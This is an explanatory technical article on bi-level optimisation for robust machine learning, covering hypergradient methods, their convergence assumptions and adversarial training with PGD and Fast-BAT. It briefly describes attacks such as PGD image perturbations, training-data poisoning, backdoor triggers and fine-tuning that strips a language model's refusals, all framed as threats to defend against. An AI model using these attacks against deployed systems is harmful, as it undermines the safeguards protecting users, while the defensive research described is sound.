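# Bi-level optimisation for robust and trustworthy machine learning models

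## What a bi-level problem is

A bi-level problem is an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem inside it. One party chooses first, a second party sees that choice and does whatever is best for itself, and the first party's result depends on both decisions. A government that sets road tolls is in this position because its revenue depends on the routes drivers take once they know the tolls. In machine learning, the second party is often a training algorithm or a hypothetical attacker. Researchers use bi-level problems to train models that hold up when someone alters their inputs, poisons their training data or retrains them for a harmful purpose.

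The idea goes back to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market where a dominant firm, the leader, sets its output knowing how a smaller firm, the follower, will react. Bracken and McGill brought the idea into mathematical optimisation in 1973 with *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*, whose title describes the structure of a bi-level problem.

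### Leader and follower in symbols

Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023), in the tutorial *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, write θ for the variable that the leader controls and φ for the one that the follower controls. Each player has a loss, a number it tries to make small: f(θ, φ) for the leader and g(θ, φ) for the follower. If φ(θ) stands for the follower's best response to a given θ, the bi-level problem is:

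minimise f(θ, φ(θ)) over θ, where φ(θ) minimises g(θ, φ) over φ.

The leader chooses θ in the outer problem, and the follower chooses φ in the inner problem. Many papers call these the upper and lower levels. The follower takes θ as given, while the leader accounts for how φ changes with θ.

A bi-level problem need not involve two real players. In the lecture notes *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, Salas (2025) explains that it can be interpreted as the leader's problem alone, with the inner problem serving as the leader's model of how something else will react. This interpretation suits machine learning well, but it has a weakness in that the leader's model can be wrong.

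### A worked example

Take a single number θ and a single number φ, with these losses:

outer loss f = ½(φ − 3)² + ½θ²

inner loss g = ½(φ − 2θ)²

The outer loss is lower when φ is closer to 3 and θ is closer to zero, but the leader controls only θ. The follower responds by setting φ(θ) = 2θ. Substituting this into the outer loss gives a function of θ alone, ½(2θ − 3)² + ½θ². Its slope is 2(2θ − 3) + θ = 5θ − 6, which is zero at θ = 1.2. The follower then sets φ = 2.4, and the outer loss is 0.18 + 0.72 = 0.9, the lowest value that any θ can give.

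The slope is the sum of a direct part and an indirect part. The direct part, θ, is the leader's penalty for moving. The indirect part, 2(2θ − 3), comes through the follower, because each unit of θ shifts φ by two units and each unit of φ changes the outer loss by φ − 3. The rate at which the inner solution shifts with θ, here 2, is the implicit gradient, and the whole slope is the hypergradient. At θ = 1.2 the two parts are 1.2 and −1.2, so the slope is zero.

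If the leader ignores the follower's response and keeps only the direct part of the slope, which is θ, it settles on θ = 0. The follower answers with φ = 0, and the outer loss is 4.5, five times its value at the bi-level solution. Setting θ = 0 does minimise the outer loss for any fixed φ, but φ changes with θ.

The pair (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium, where each player does the best it can given what the other is doing. Stackelberg's market shows the same contrast. In the version Salas works through, two firms with equal costs each earn one ninth of a sum fixed by demand and costs when each takes the other's output as given. A leader who anticipates the follower's reaction earns one eighth of that sum, 12.5% more, while the follower's profit drops to one sixteenth of it.

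### How it differs from similar problems

A common shortcut is to add the two losses and minimise the sum over both variables at once. In the example, this gives θ = 1 and φ = 2.5, with an outer loss of 0.625. This appears better than the bi-level answer, but φ = 2.5 is a compromise between the two losses and does not minimise the inner loss at θ = 1. Solving the inner problem again at θ = 1 gives φ = 2, which raises the outer loss to 1.0.

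Putting a weight λ on the inner loss moves the minimum of the sum to θ = 6λ/(1 + 5λ), which is 1 for λ = 1 and about 1.18 for λ = 10, and approaches 1.2 as λ grows. So a sum can approximate a bi-level problem if the weight heavily penalises leaving the inner problem unsolved. Even the unweighted sum comes within 0.1 of the best outer loss here, whereas ignoring the response gives a loss 3.6 above the best. A bi-level method therefore has to be tested against a well-tuned sum of losses, because beating a method that ignores the response is much weaker evidence.

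Min-max problems are a special case in which the follower maximises the loss that the leader minimises, so g = −f. Training a model against an attacker who alters its inputs usually takes this form. In the example, such a follower would move φ as far from 3 as possible. If φ had to stay between −1 and 5, the follower would choose −1 whatever the leader did, and the leader could do no better than θ = 0, with a loss of 8. In the original example, the leader can influence φ through its choice of θ because the follower tries only to match 2θ, regardless of the leader's loss.

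Min-max problems are also easier to solve, as Zhang and colleagues explain. When the follower is free to choose any φ and has found the one that maximises f, a tiny change in φ leaves f the same. The indirect part of the hypergradient is therefore zero, so the leader can safely ignore it. In a general bi-level problem, the follower optimises a different function, and ignoring the indirect part can lead to results like the 4.5 in the example.

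An ordinary constrained problem has limits that someone can write down before solving it, such as φ ≤ 2. In a bi-level problem, the limit is that φ must solve the inner problem. In the example, one line of algebra turned that limit into φ = 2θ, which made the problem an ordinary one. Nobody can do the same for a neural network with millions of weights. Pujara and Sinha (2025) note in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* that the mapping from the leader's choice to the follower's best responses is unknown in advance. In practice, one learns about it by running the inner optimiser for one value of θ at a time.

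That mapping can also complicate the leader's problem when each loss is easy to handle by itself. Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues, in *Bilevel Learning*, give an example in which the outer loss is φ and the inner loss is (φ − (θ³ − θ))². The leader must then minimise θ³ − θ, a curve with a hill and a valley, on which a method that moves downhill can end up in different places depending on where it starts. Wang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization*, lists this among the structural difficulties of the field, noting that the set of permitted pairs (θ, φ) is typically non-convex even if every inner problem is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima.

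A further complication is that the follower may have several equally good responses. In an example from Salas, the leader minimises |θ| + φ, and the follower minimises −θφ with φ between 0 and 1. The follower picks φ = 0 if θ is negative and φ = 1 if θ is positive, but at θ = 0 all values of φ are equally good. In the optimistic version, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the leader's best choice is θ = 0, with a loss of 0. In the pessimistic version, the follower breaks ties against the leader, so the loss at θ = 0 is 1. Negative values of θ can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0 but never to 0, so no best choice exists.

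This matters for neural networks, whose training losses have many minima. Grazzi and colleagues note that in practice, which minimum is selected depends on the training algorithm and its starting point, not on a friendly or hostile follower.

### Robustness, trustworthiness and how researchers measure them

Robustness, in the usage of Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, is the ability of a system to withstand attacks on its security and privacy. Trustworthiness is wider. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) includes validity, safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. Bi-level methods address only some of this ground:

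- altered inputs, where an attacker changes what a finished model sees;
- poisoned data, where an attacker has tampered with the examples a model learns from;
- distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data because they come from another time or place;
- fairness, where a model should serve different groups of people comparably well;
- safety after fine-tuning, where a model should go on refusing harmful requests after further training;
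- removal of knowledge, where a model should lose a dangerous capability or the influence of particular data.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further to adapt it to a particular task or domain. It is routine and mostly benign, but it can also remove a language model's refusals. Vassilev and colleagues list this as an attack called "fine-tuning circumvention".

For classifiers, the most basic measure is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test items that a model classifies correctly. Measuring resistance to attack also requires a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to an input. For small colour images the budget is commonly 8/255, meaning that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may shift by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test items that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack within the budget.

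Clean and robust accuracy can differ widely, so a paper needs to report both. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examine an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares 186 models trained to resist attack. The most robust of those for CIFAR-10 at this budget has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Models trained to resist attack have usually had lower clean accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 models in this comparison average about 7.6 points less than conventionally trained models of the same or a closely related design.

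Ideally, robust accuracy would count the items for which no permitted alteration succeeds. Nobody can try every alteration, so Salvatore and colleagues treat the measured figure as an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. The choice of attack can also change which of two models ranks higher. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of existing classifiers on 1,000 photographs, under two attacks with the same budget of 4/255. One classifier scores 48.4% under PGD100, an attack that improves its alteration over 100 small steps, and 42.4% under AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods. Another scores 46.0% and 43.1%, so it ranks below the first under PGD100 but above it under AutoAttack, though by only seven photographs.

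The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wants, so defenders try to lower it. For a language model, that result is a harmful answer. For a model with a backdoor, it is a misclassification that someone planted during training. The backdoor takes effect only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which can be as simple as a white square in the corner of a picture.

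### The argument for bi-level methods

The case for applying bi-level methods to these problems rests on three premises. First, the inner problem represents a response that will actually occur, and the outer loss measures what people care about. Second, the algorithm comes close to solving the bi-level problem. Third, the gain holds under conditions that training did not simulate. A method can satisfy one of these premises without satisfying the others.

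Stating the right problem begins with deciding who moves first. Grazzi and colleagues observe that conflicts between an attacker and a learner appear in both orders, with the attacker leading when the question is how much damage poisoned data can do, and the learner leading when it prepares for altered inputs. The outer loss also needs care, because researchers often compute it on a validation set, a sample of examples kept apart from the training data, to estimate performance on unseen data. A leader with many variables to adjust can fit the peculiarities of that sample without improving performance on new data.

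The problem is hard to solve at the scale of neural networks, so practical algorithms use an approximate inner solution. The two-variable example shows how this can worsen the outer loss. Suppose the algorithm has the follower take one step, from φ = 0 halfway to 2θ. It then treats the response as φ = θ and chooses θ = 1.5. The follower's full response is φ = 3, which gives an outer loss of 1.125, worse than the 1.0 from adding the losses.

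An exact solution can still perform poorly if the real response differs from the simulated one, as when an attacker uses another method or someone fine-tunes the model on other data. Suppose the real follower responds with φ = 4θ instead of 2θ. The bi-level solution, θ = 1.2, then gives an outer loss of 2.34, while θ = 1, which was worse in the simulated problem, gives 1.0.

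## How bi-level problems are solved in practice

A neural network's response to its training data cannot be written as a formula, so practical methods must approximate it. Implicit methods use the curvature of the inner loss to estimate how the response changes. Unrolling differentiates through the steps of the inner optimiser, and penalty methods merge the two levels into one problem.

### Deriving the hypergradient

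If φ(θ) minimises a smooth inner loss and nothing restricts φ, the slope of the loss in φ is zero at that point:

∇φ g(θ, φ(θ)) = 0

This stationarity condition holds for every θ. A small change in θ disturbs the slope directly, and the resulting shift in φ has to bring it back to zero. The two effects therefore cancel:

∇²φθ g + H · dφ/dθ = 0

Here ∇²φθ g contains the mixed second derivatives, which measure how the slope in φ changes with θ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in φ, and it measures how sharply the inner loss curves in each direction. Solving for dφ/dθ gives the implicit gradient, and substituting that into the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

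dφ/dθ = −H⁻¹ ∇²φθ g

hypergradient = ∇θ f − (∇²φθ g)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇φ f

In the two-variable example, H is 1 and the mixed derivative is −2, so the implicit gradient is 2, as before. The inverse of H appears because curvature determines how far φ must move before the slope is zero again. With a curvature of 0.01 instead of 1, the same disturbance would move φ a hundred times as far.

For an inner problem with m variables, the Hessian H has m² entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of m³ operations, as Grazzi and colleagues point out. Even a network with a million weights, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would fill about 4 terabytes at four bytes each.

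### Why min-max problems avoid the inverse

In a min-max problem with an unrestricted follower, the term containing H⁻¹ vanishes because ∇φ f is zero at the best response. Attackers are usually restricted by a perturbation budget, a case covered by a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. If the permitted set of φ does not depend on θ and the maximiser is unique, then under mild conditions the gradient of the maximum with respect to θ is ∇θ f, evaluated at the maximiser.

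The min-max version of the example, with φ confined between −1 and 5, shows why. The follower keeps φ at −1, where the outer loss still has a slope of −4 in φ. But φ does not change with θ, so the follower's response contributes nothing to the outer gradient.

When the follower optimises its own loss g, ∇φ g is zero at the solution but ∇φ f generally is not, as in the original example. Danskin's theorem therefore does not justify dropping the response term in this case. The theorem also does not strictly apply when an attack algorithm stops before reaching the maximum, although the error is small if the attack comes close.

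### Approximating the inverse Hessian

Implicit methods need only the product H⁻¹∇φ f, so they never form H⁻¹ itself. This product is the vector v that solves Hv = ∇φ f. Automatic differentiation, the technique software uses to compute neural network gradients, can multiply H by a vector without storing H. This takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. A rougher alternative is to move φ a short distance along the vector and divide the change in the gradient by that distance.

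The conjugate gradient method finds v by minimising ½vᵀHv − vᵀ∇φ f, whose minimiser solves the linear system. Each step needs one multiplication by H and moves in a direction that preserves the progress of earlier steps. In their tutorial, Zhang and colleagues rank this as the most computationally demanding of the common approximations and note that it slows down when the inner problem is badly conditioned, meaning its curvature is much greater in some directions than others.

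The Neumann series writes the inverse as an infinite sum:

H⁻¹ = α [I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + …]

The step size α is small enough for the terms to shrink. With a single curvature of 0.5 and α = 1, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2, the inverse of 0.5. Ten terms give 1.998. With a curvature of 0.01, ten terms give only 9.6, while the inverse is 100. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine et al., 2022) shows that truncating the series after K terms acts roughly like adding 1/(αK) to every curvature. The truncated series therefore approximates the follower's response well in sharply curved directions but understates it in flat ones, where it can be largest.

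The approximation that needs the least computation replaces H with cI, a multiple of the identity matrix, so that inversion becomes division by c. Zhang and colleagues derive it by adding (c/2)‖φ‖² to the inner loss and treating the rest of the loss as having no curvature. They defend this for networks with ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions. That argument applies better to a network's output than to a loss computed from the output, because the loss is usually curved, so in practice c is a setting to tune. In the example, the correct value of c is 1. If the follower's response is exact but the leader assumes c = 2, the leader settles on θ = 1.0, with an outer loss of 1.0. With c = ½ it settles on θ = 1.33, with an outer loss of 0.94. The best possible outer loss is 0.9. A very large c gives nearly the same solution as ignoring the follower's response.

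An implicit method thus has two sources of error, the approximate inner solution and the approximate v. When the inner loss is smooth and strongly convex (meaning it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction), Grazzi and colleagues bound the hypergradient error by a weighted sum of the two. Reducing one error does not correct the other, so an accurate hypergradient requires both running the inner optimiser for long enough and computing v accurately.

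### Unrolling the inner optimiser

Unrolling replaces φ(θ) with φK, the result of K optimiser steps from a chosen starting point. With gradient descent and a step size β, each step is:

φk = φk−1 − β ∇φ g(θ, φk−1)

Since θ appears in every step, φK is an ordinary function of θ, and automatic differentiation can compute its derivative. Writing Zk for the derivative of φk with respect to θ, the chain rule gives:

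Zk = (I − βH) Zk−1 − β ∇²φθ g

In the example, starting from φ = 0 with β = ½, this becomes Zk = ½Zk−1 + 1, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the true response of 2. Minimising the outer loss at φK gives θ = 1.5 with one step, 1.38 with two and 1.22 with five, compared with the exact 1.2. When the inner loss is quadratic and the starting point does not depend on θ, K steps of unrolling and K terms of the Neumann series give the same implicit gradient. So unrolling also understates the response in flat directions, because gradient descent moves slowly along them.

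The derivative can be computed in two orders, which need different amounts of memory. Forward unrolling updates Zk alongside φk and discards the earlier steps, but Zk has one entry for every pair of inner and outer variables. With a million weights and a thousand outer variables, that is a billion numbers. Backward unrolling computes only with vectors, but it must keep all K intermediate values of φ until the inner run has finished. For a hundred steps and a million weights, that is 100 million numbers, not including the memory the network needs to compute each gradient. Truncated unrolling saves memory by differentiating through only some of the steps, but adds a further error.

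An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry can also remove the response from the calculation. The derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so if the starting point does not depend on θ, automatic differentiation gives a zero derivative of φK with respect to θ. Zhang and colleagues present this as a computationally light variant that needs no implicit gradient. In the example, however, it would leave the leader with only the direct part of the slope and send θ to 0.

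Unrolling has an advantage if the real follower also stops early. Grazzi and colleagues note that it computes the exact gradient of the outer loss at φK. If someone will train a model for twenty steps from a known starting point, the twenty-step problem is the right one to solve, and solving the inner problem fully would misrepresent what happens. If the real follower may train for two thousand steps, unrolling twenty steps still gives an exact gradient, but for the wrong problem.

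### Penalty methods

Penalty methods avoid second derivatives altogether. They begin with the value function V(θ), the lowest inner loss that the follower can reach for a given θ. The condition that φ solves the inner problem is then the same as g(θ, φ) ≤ V(θ). Moving this condition into the objective gives a problem with a single level:

minimise f(θ, φ) + λ [g(θ, φ) − V(θ)] over θ and φ

The term in brackets is the follower's excess loss, and λ sets how heavily it is penalised. In the example, the follower can always reach a loss of zero, so V is zero and the method reduces to the weighted sum of losses. That sum gave θ = 1.0 for a weight of 1 and θ = 1.18 for a weight of 10.

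V matters when the lowest reachable inner loss depends on θ. Suppose the inner loss in the example had an extra term, ½θ². The follower cannot affect this term, so its response is still 2θ and the bi-level solution is still 1.2. But a plain weighted sum moves away from that solution as the weight grows, giving θ = 0.75 with a weight of 1 and θ = 0.37 with a weight of 10, because the leader now gains from making the inner loss small. Subtracting V(θ) = ½θ² cancels the extra term and restores the solutions for these weights to θ = 1.0 and θ = 1.18. A sum of the two losses can therefore safely replace a bi-level problem only if V is constant or nearly so.

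An algorithm can solve the penalised problem with two inner runs for each update of θ. One run minimises g and gives φ*. The other minimises f + λg and gives φλ, which the outer loss pulls slightly away from φ*. Danskin's theorem applies to minima as well as maxima, so the slope of V is simply ∇θ g at φ*. The estimated hypergradient is:

∇θ f(θ, φλ) + λ [∇θ g(θ, φλ) − ∇θ g(θ, φ*)]

At θ = 1 in the example, the true hypergradient is −1. The estimate uses two ordinary gradients instead of the inverse Hessian. With a weight of λ = 10, φ* = 2 and φλ = 2.09, and the estimate is −0.82. It moves to −0.98 when λ = 100. The error falls roughly in proportion to 1/λ, and *BRIDGE* (2026), which trains language-model agents that retrieve documents, relies on the same property.

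This method stores two copies of the inner variables, but no Hessian products or history of inner steps. The weight λ is hard to choose because φ can drift from the inner solution when λ is small, but a large λ makes the combined loss so steep in some directions that the optimiser must take very small steps. Grazzi and colleagues describe F2SA, an algorithm that raises λ on a schedule and reduces its step size to match.

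The table shows the θ where each method settles in the example, and the outer loss after the follower has fully responded. The Neumann rows use α = ½ and an exact inner solution.

| Method | θ | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|
| Response ignored | 0 | 4.500 |
| Implicit, 1 Neumann term | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Implicit, 5 Neumann terms | 1.19 | 0.900 |
| Unrolling, 1 step | 1.50 | 1.125 |
| Unrolling, 2 steps | 1.38 | 0.985 |
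| Unrolling, 5 steps | 1.22 | 0.901 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 1.18 | 0.901 |
| Exact | 1.20 | 0.900 |

All three approaches come close with little computation, but the example is easy because its inner loss has a single direction, with a curvature of 1. The loss of a neural network has many nearly flat directions, and along these, five steps or five terms would recover very little of the response.

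### What convergence theorems assume and promise

The standard theorems for implicit methods and unrolling assume a smooth, strongly convex inner loss, which guarantees a single inner solution that varies smoothly with θ. They also assume that the inner problem has no constraints, or only simple linear ones.

Even a simple constraint can make the follower's response non-differentiable. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the follower minimises (θ − φ)² subject to ½ ≤ φ ≤ 1. Its response is φ = ½ when θ ≤ ½, and φ = θ when ½ ≤ θ ≤ 1. The response has a kink at θ = ½, so the hypergradient does not exist there.

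Under these assumptions, the theorems guarantee that the algorithm will reach a point where the hypergradient is nearly zero, known as a stationary point, but this may not be the best solution. In the example from Grazzi and colleagues where the leader ends up minimising θ³ − θ, a descent method that starts at θ = 1 stops near 0.58, with a loss of about −0.38. The loss is lower at θ = −2, where it equals −6, and it falls without limit as θ decreases further.

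The theorems also bound how the amount of work grows with the accuracy required. Let ε be the largest squared length of the hypergradient that counts as nearly zero. With exact gradients, the best implicit methods need on the order of 1/ε evaluations, the same rate as for ordinary non-convex optimisation. With gradients estimated from random samples of data, the first method with such a guarantee needed on the order of 1/ε³ samples, and later ones reduced this to 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, leaving constants aside, the number of samples falls from a million to ten thousand. Much of the improvement came from warm starts, in which each inner run begins where the previous one ended.

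Neural networks violate the main assumption because their training loss is not convex in the weights. Adding a large enough multiple of ‖φ‖² can make a loss strongly convex, but if the loss is far from convex, the multiple has to be so large that it changes the problem. Some proofs use the weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared slope to be at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss. This condition allows many inner solutions but rules out any point where the slope is zero and the loss is above its minimum. Grazzi and colleagues observe that researchers still apply the algorithms when the inner loss is non-convex, with varying success. For most of the models in question, the claim that an algorithm nearly solves the bi-level problem therefore rests on experiments.

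### When the inner problem has many solutions

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit its data in many ways. If S(θ) is the set of all inner solutions for a given θ, the two ways of breaking ties can be written as:

optimistic: minimise over θ the smallest f(θ, φ) with φ in S(θ)

pessimistic: minimise over θ the largest f(θ, φ) with φ in S(θ)

The best pessimistic value can never be lower than the best optimistic one. If the leader picks θ assuming the follower will break ties in its favour, and the follower breaks them against it, the result is at least as bad as the best pessimistic value. In *Hyperparameter Tuning Through Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization*, Apaydin Ustun, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters for linear two-class classifiers. The leader set the hyperparameters (the training settings) to reduce the loss on ten validation examples.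 With only five training examples, the optimistic classifiers did little better than guessing on test data, averaged over ten random splits. The pessimistic ones were clearly more accurate, and their accuracy depended much less on the amount of training data. These models were small enough to solve to global optimality. The pessimistic version adds a third level, the search for the worst inner solution, which is far harder for a deep network.

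Most bi-level algorithms in machine learning solve neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic version of the problem, because which inner solution they reach depends partly on where they start. Vicol and colleagues compare cold starts, which reset the inner variables to the same initial values after every change in θ, with warm starts, which continue from the previous inner solution. The two can reach different solutions when the inner problem has many, but they reach the same one if the inner loss is strongly convex and each inner run converges.

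Suppose the inner loss is (φ₁ + φ₂ − θ)², where φ₁ and φ₂ are the inner weights. For θ = 2, every pair of weights that sums to 2 is a solution. Gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts, so it reaches the solution closest to its starting point. A cold start always begins at the same point, and from (0, 0) it reaches (1, 1). A warm start begins where the previous value of θ left the weights, so its solution depends on earlier values of θ. From (3, 0), for example, it reaches (2.5, −0.5). The inner loss is zero in both cases, but an outer loss that depends on φ₁ would differ.

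Vicol and colleagues measured the size of this trace in dataset distillation, where the outer problem optimises a tiny artificial dataset and the inner problem trains a model on it. The outer loss is the trained model's loss on the original data. They used 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and allowed a single artificial image with an adjustable label. The model classified 30.7% of the original images correctly with cold starts and 90.8% with warm starts. But when they trained a new model on the final artificial image, accuracy fell to 12.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The warm-started weights had accumulated information from all the earlier versions of the image, which changed throughout the process.

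The same happened when the outer problem learned to alter training images. On MNIST, accuracy was 92.8% with warm starts and 9.2% after retraining. The outer loss from a warm-started run therefore describes the pair of outer and inner variables that the run produced. That figure may be fair if someone deploys the trained weights, but the benefit can disappear if they keep only the outer variables, such as example weights or training settings, and train a new model with them. In that case, they should test the retrained model.

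### Progress on non-convex inner problems

Many methods for non-convex inner problems replace the requirement that φ minimise g with the weaker one that the slope of g be zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity*, give a two-variable example in which this fails. In the notation used here, the losses are:

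outer loss f = (θ − 2)² + φ²

inner loss g = ¼φ⁴ − ½θφ²

For positive θ, the inner loss is lowest where φ² = θ. Its slope is also zero at φ = 0, but that point is a local maximum between two minima. A method that checks only the slope can therefore settle on θ = 2 and φ = 0, which appears to be a perfect solution because the outer loss is 0. Minimising the inner loss at θ = 2 gives φ² = 2, which raises the outer loss to 2. The true solution is θ = 1.5, with an outer loss of 1.75. The four existing methods tested on this problem all stopped at points like φ = 0.

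The PROBE algorithm gives the inner parameters φ a small random push whenever the inner slope is close to zero. If the inner loss then falls by enough, the descent continues from the new position. Otherwise, the algorithm accepts the point it had before the push. To compute how the inner solution responds to the outer variables, PROBE adds a small multiple of the identity to the Hessian and solves the linear system by conjugate gradient, reducing the multiple over time. The theorem for PROBE covers general non-convex inner losses. It guarantees a local inner minimum, though not necessarily the lowest one, provided that every point of zero slope that is not a local minimum has a direction in which the loss curves downward. The inner runs must also grow roughly as the 1.6th power of the number of outer updates, so the hundredth run is more than a thousand times as long as the first. The theorem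 covers only exact gradients, whereas training on large datasets normally relies on random samples.

The experiment with a language model used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion weights. The outer problem was to adjust the mix of training data to lower the loss on validation examples. Two of the earlier methods failed to converge. The other two reached much lower outer losses, and PROBE ran faster than all four. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues removed the random pushes from PROBE, the outer loss got worse, even though the inner loss looked better. They attribute this to points like the hump in the small example. The evidence is indirect, because the two runs produced different data mixes, and inner losses on different mixes are not directly comparable.

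Penalty methods have a related weakness. Without the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, they can stop before solving the inner problem, because a nearly zero slope of g − V does not imply that g − V is small. For inner problems with few variables, *A Discretization Approach for Bilevel Optimization with Low-Dimensional and Non-Convex Lower-Level* (Jiang, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2025) estimates V by evaluating g at many sample points that cover the permitted set. The main part of the error bound shrinks as k^(−1/m), for k points and m inner variables. Halving it takes twice as many points for one variable, about a thousand times as many for ten, and infeasibly many for a neural network. The method suits problems such as choosing how to weight the predictions of a few models.

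### First-order methods for large models

Progress at the scale of language models has come mainly from methods that use only first derivatives. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) attributes the poor scaling of implicit methods and unrolling to their nested loops and second derivatives. It cites ScaleBiO, a first-order method that has reweighted training data for language models over billions of tokens. *BRIDGE* uses the penalty estimate because both of its levels are large neural networks, which makes the inverse Hessian infeasible to compute.

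Memory is still a constraint. *BROS* (2026) reduces memory use by restricting parts of the calculation to randomly chosen subspaces with far fewer dimensions than the full set of weights. The intermediate values that a network stores while computing gradients still take up space. The convergence proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent but not the more elaborate optimisers common in language-model training.

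Handling constraints on the inner problem also takes less computation than it used to. Earlier first-order methods penalised violations of inequality constraints and needed time on the order of 1/ε to compute a hypergradient with error ε. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) identifies the constraints that bind at the solution and treats them as equalities, which reduces the time to the order of log(1/ε). For an error of one in a million, ignoring constants, this reduces a million units of work to about fourteen. The result applies to convex constraints, so it does not remove the difficulty of a non-convex inner loss.

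## Training against an attacker who alters the input

Adversarial training puts an attacker in the inner problem. For each training image, the attacker searches for the small alteration that raises the model's loss the most. The outer optimiser then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the altered image. With θ for the model's weights and δ for the alteration, the problem is:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of the largest ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) with δ in C

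Here x is an image, y is its correct label, ℓ is the training loss, and C is the set of alterations within the perturbation budget ε. Aleksander Madry and colleagues formalised this min-max problem in 2018, and most later defences build on it.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.3 when p is 0.1.

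### How the attacks work

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random alteration within the budget and repeats one update:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇δ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)))

The sign of the gradient shows whether increasing a colour value would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every value by the same step α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any value outside C to the nearest permitted one. It can ignore the gradient's size because the budget limits each value separately. If the loss were linear in the image, the worst alteration would move every value by the full ε, even where the slope was tiny. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.

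After the attack, the training algorithm treats δ as fixed and updates θ with an ordinary gradient. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the attack has come close to the maximum. The attack takes most of the computation because every step needs another gradient through the network. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports one comparison in which training with seven-step PGD took 121.5 minutes to reach its best model, while a one-step method took 7.7 minutes.

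Researchers often test a finished model with AutoAttack, which consists of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes. One of these raises the loss, and the other pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. The FAB attack looks for the smallest alteration that changes the prediction, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Square Attack helps detect gradient masking, where a model's gradients no longer help an attacker although harmful alterations still exist.

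Developers can still tune a defence to a fixed set of attacks. The maintainers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack, therefore also invite adaptive attacks, according to documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

### Catastrophic and robust overfitting

One-step training is fast, but it can fail abruptly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, an attack with a single gradient step. At the end of training, the network correctly classified 94.22% of test images under FGSM, 75.43% of unaltered images, and 1.49% under ten-step PGD.

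Single-step adversarial training can fail because the step follows the slope of the loss at the starting point. If the loss surface bends sharply within the budget, that slope no longer leads to a harmful alteration. The outer optimiser can therefore reduce the training loss by bending the surface, without making the model more robust. In bi-level terms, the inner solver no longer solves the inner problem, so the outer optimiser trains on harmless alterations.

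Researchers measure how much the loss surface bends around an image with a gradient alignment score, the average cosine between the loss gradient at the image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. A score near 1 means the gradient hardly changes direction. The score drops sharply when catastrophic overfitting begins, so Fast-AT-GA adds a penalty for poor alignment to the training loss.

Robust overfitting is more gradual, and it also affects training with multi-step attacks. Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the step size for the weights), then declines as training continues. In experiments by Robey and colleagues, the robust accuracy of a network trained with ten-step PGD fell from 46.74% at its best checkpoint to 39.90% at its last. The common remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best on a validation set.

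### The inner problem in Fast-BAT

Fast-BAT, short for fast bi-level adversarial training, is the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in their 2022 paper. It replaces the multi-step attack with an inner problem that has an exact solution:

minimise (δ − z)ᵀ ∇δ ℓatk(θ, z) + (λ/2)‖δ − z‖² over δ in C

ℓatk is the attacker's loss, which the attacker minimises. In Fast-BAT it is the negative of the training loss. The first term approximates it by a straight line around a reference alteration z. The quadratic term keeps δ near z, where the approximation is more accurate, and makes the problem strongly convex.

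Without the limits in C, setting the slope to zero gives δ = z − (1/λ)∇δ ℓatk(θ, z). The limits apply to each colour value separately, so clipping this answer gives the exact constrained solution:

δ* = clip(z − (1/λ) ∇δ ℓatk(θ, z))

For a budget of 8/255, Zhang and colleagues set λ to 255/5000. If z = 0, a colour value at which the training loss has a slope of 0.001 shifts by 5/255. A slope of 0.004 would give a shift of 20/255, which clipping reduces to 8/255.

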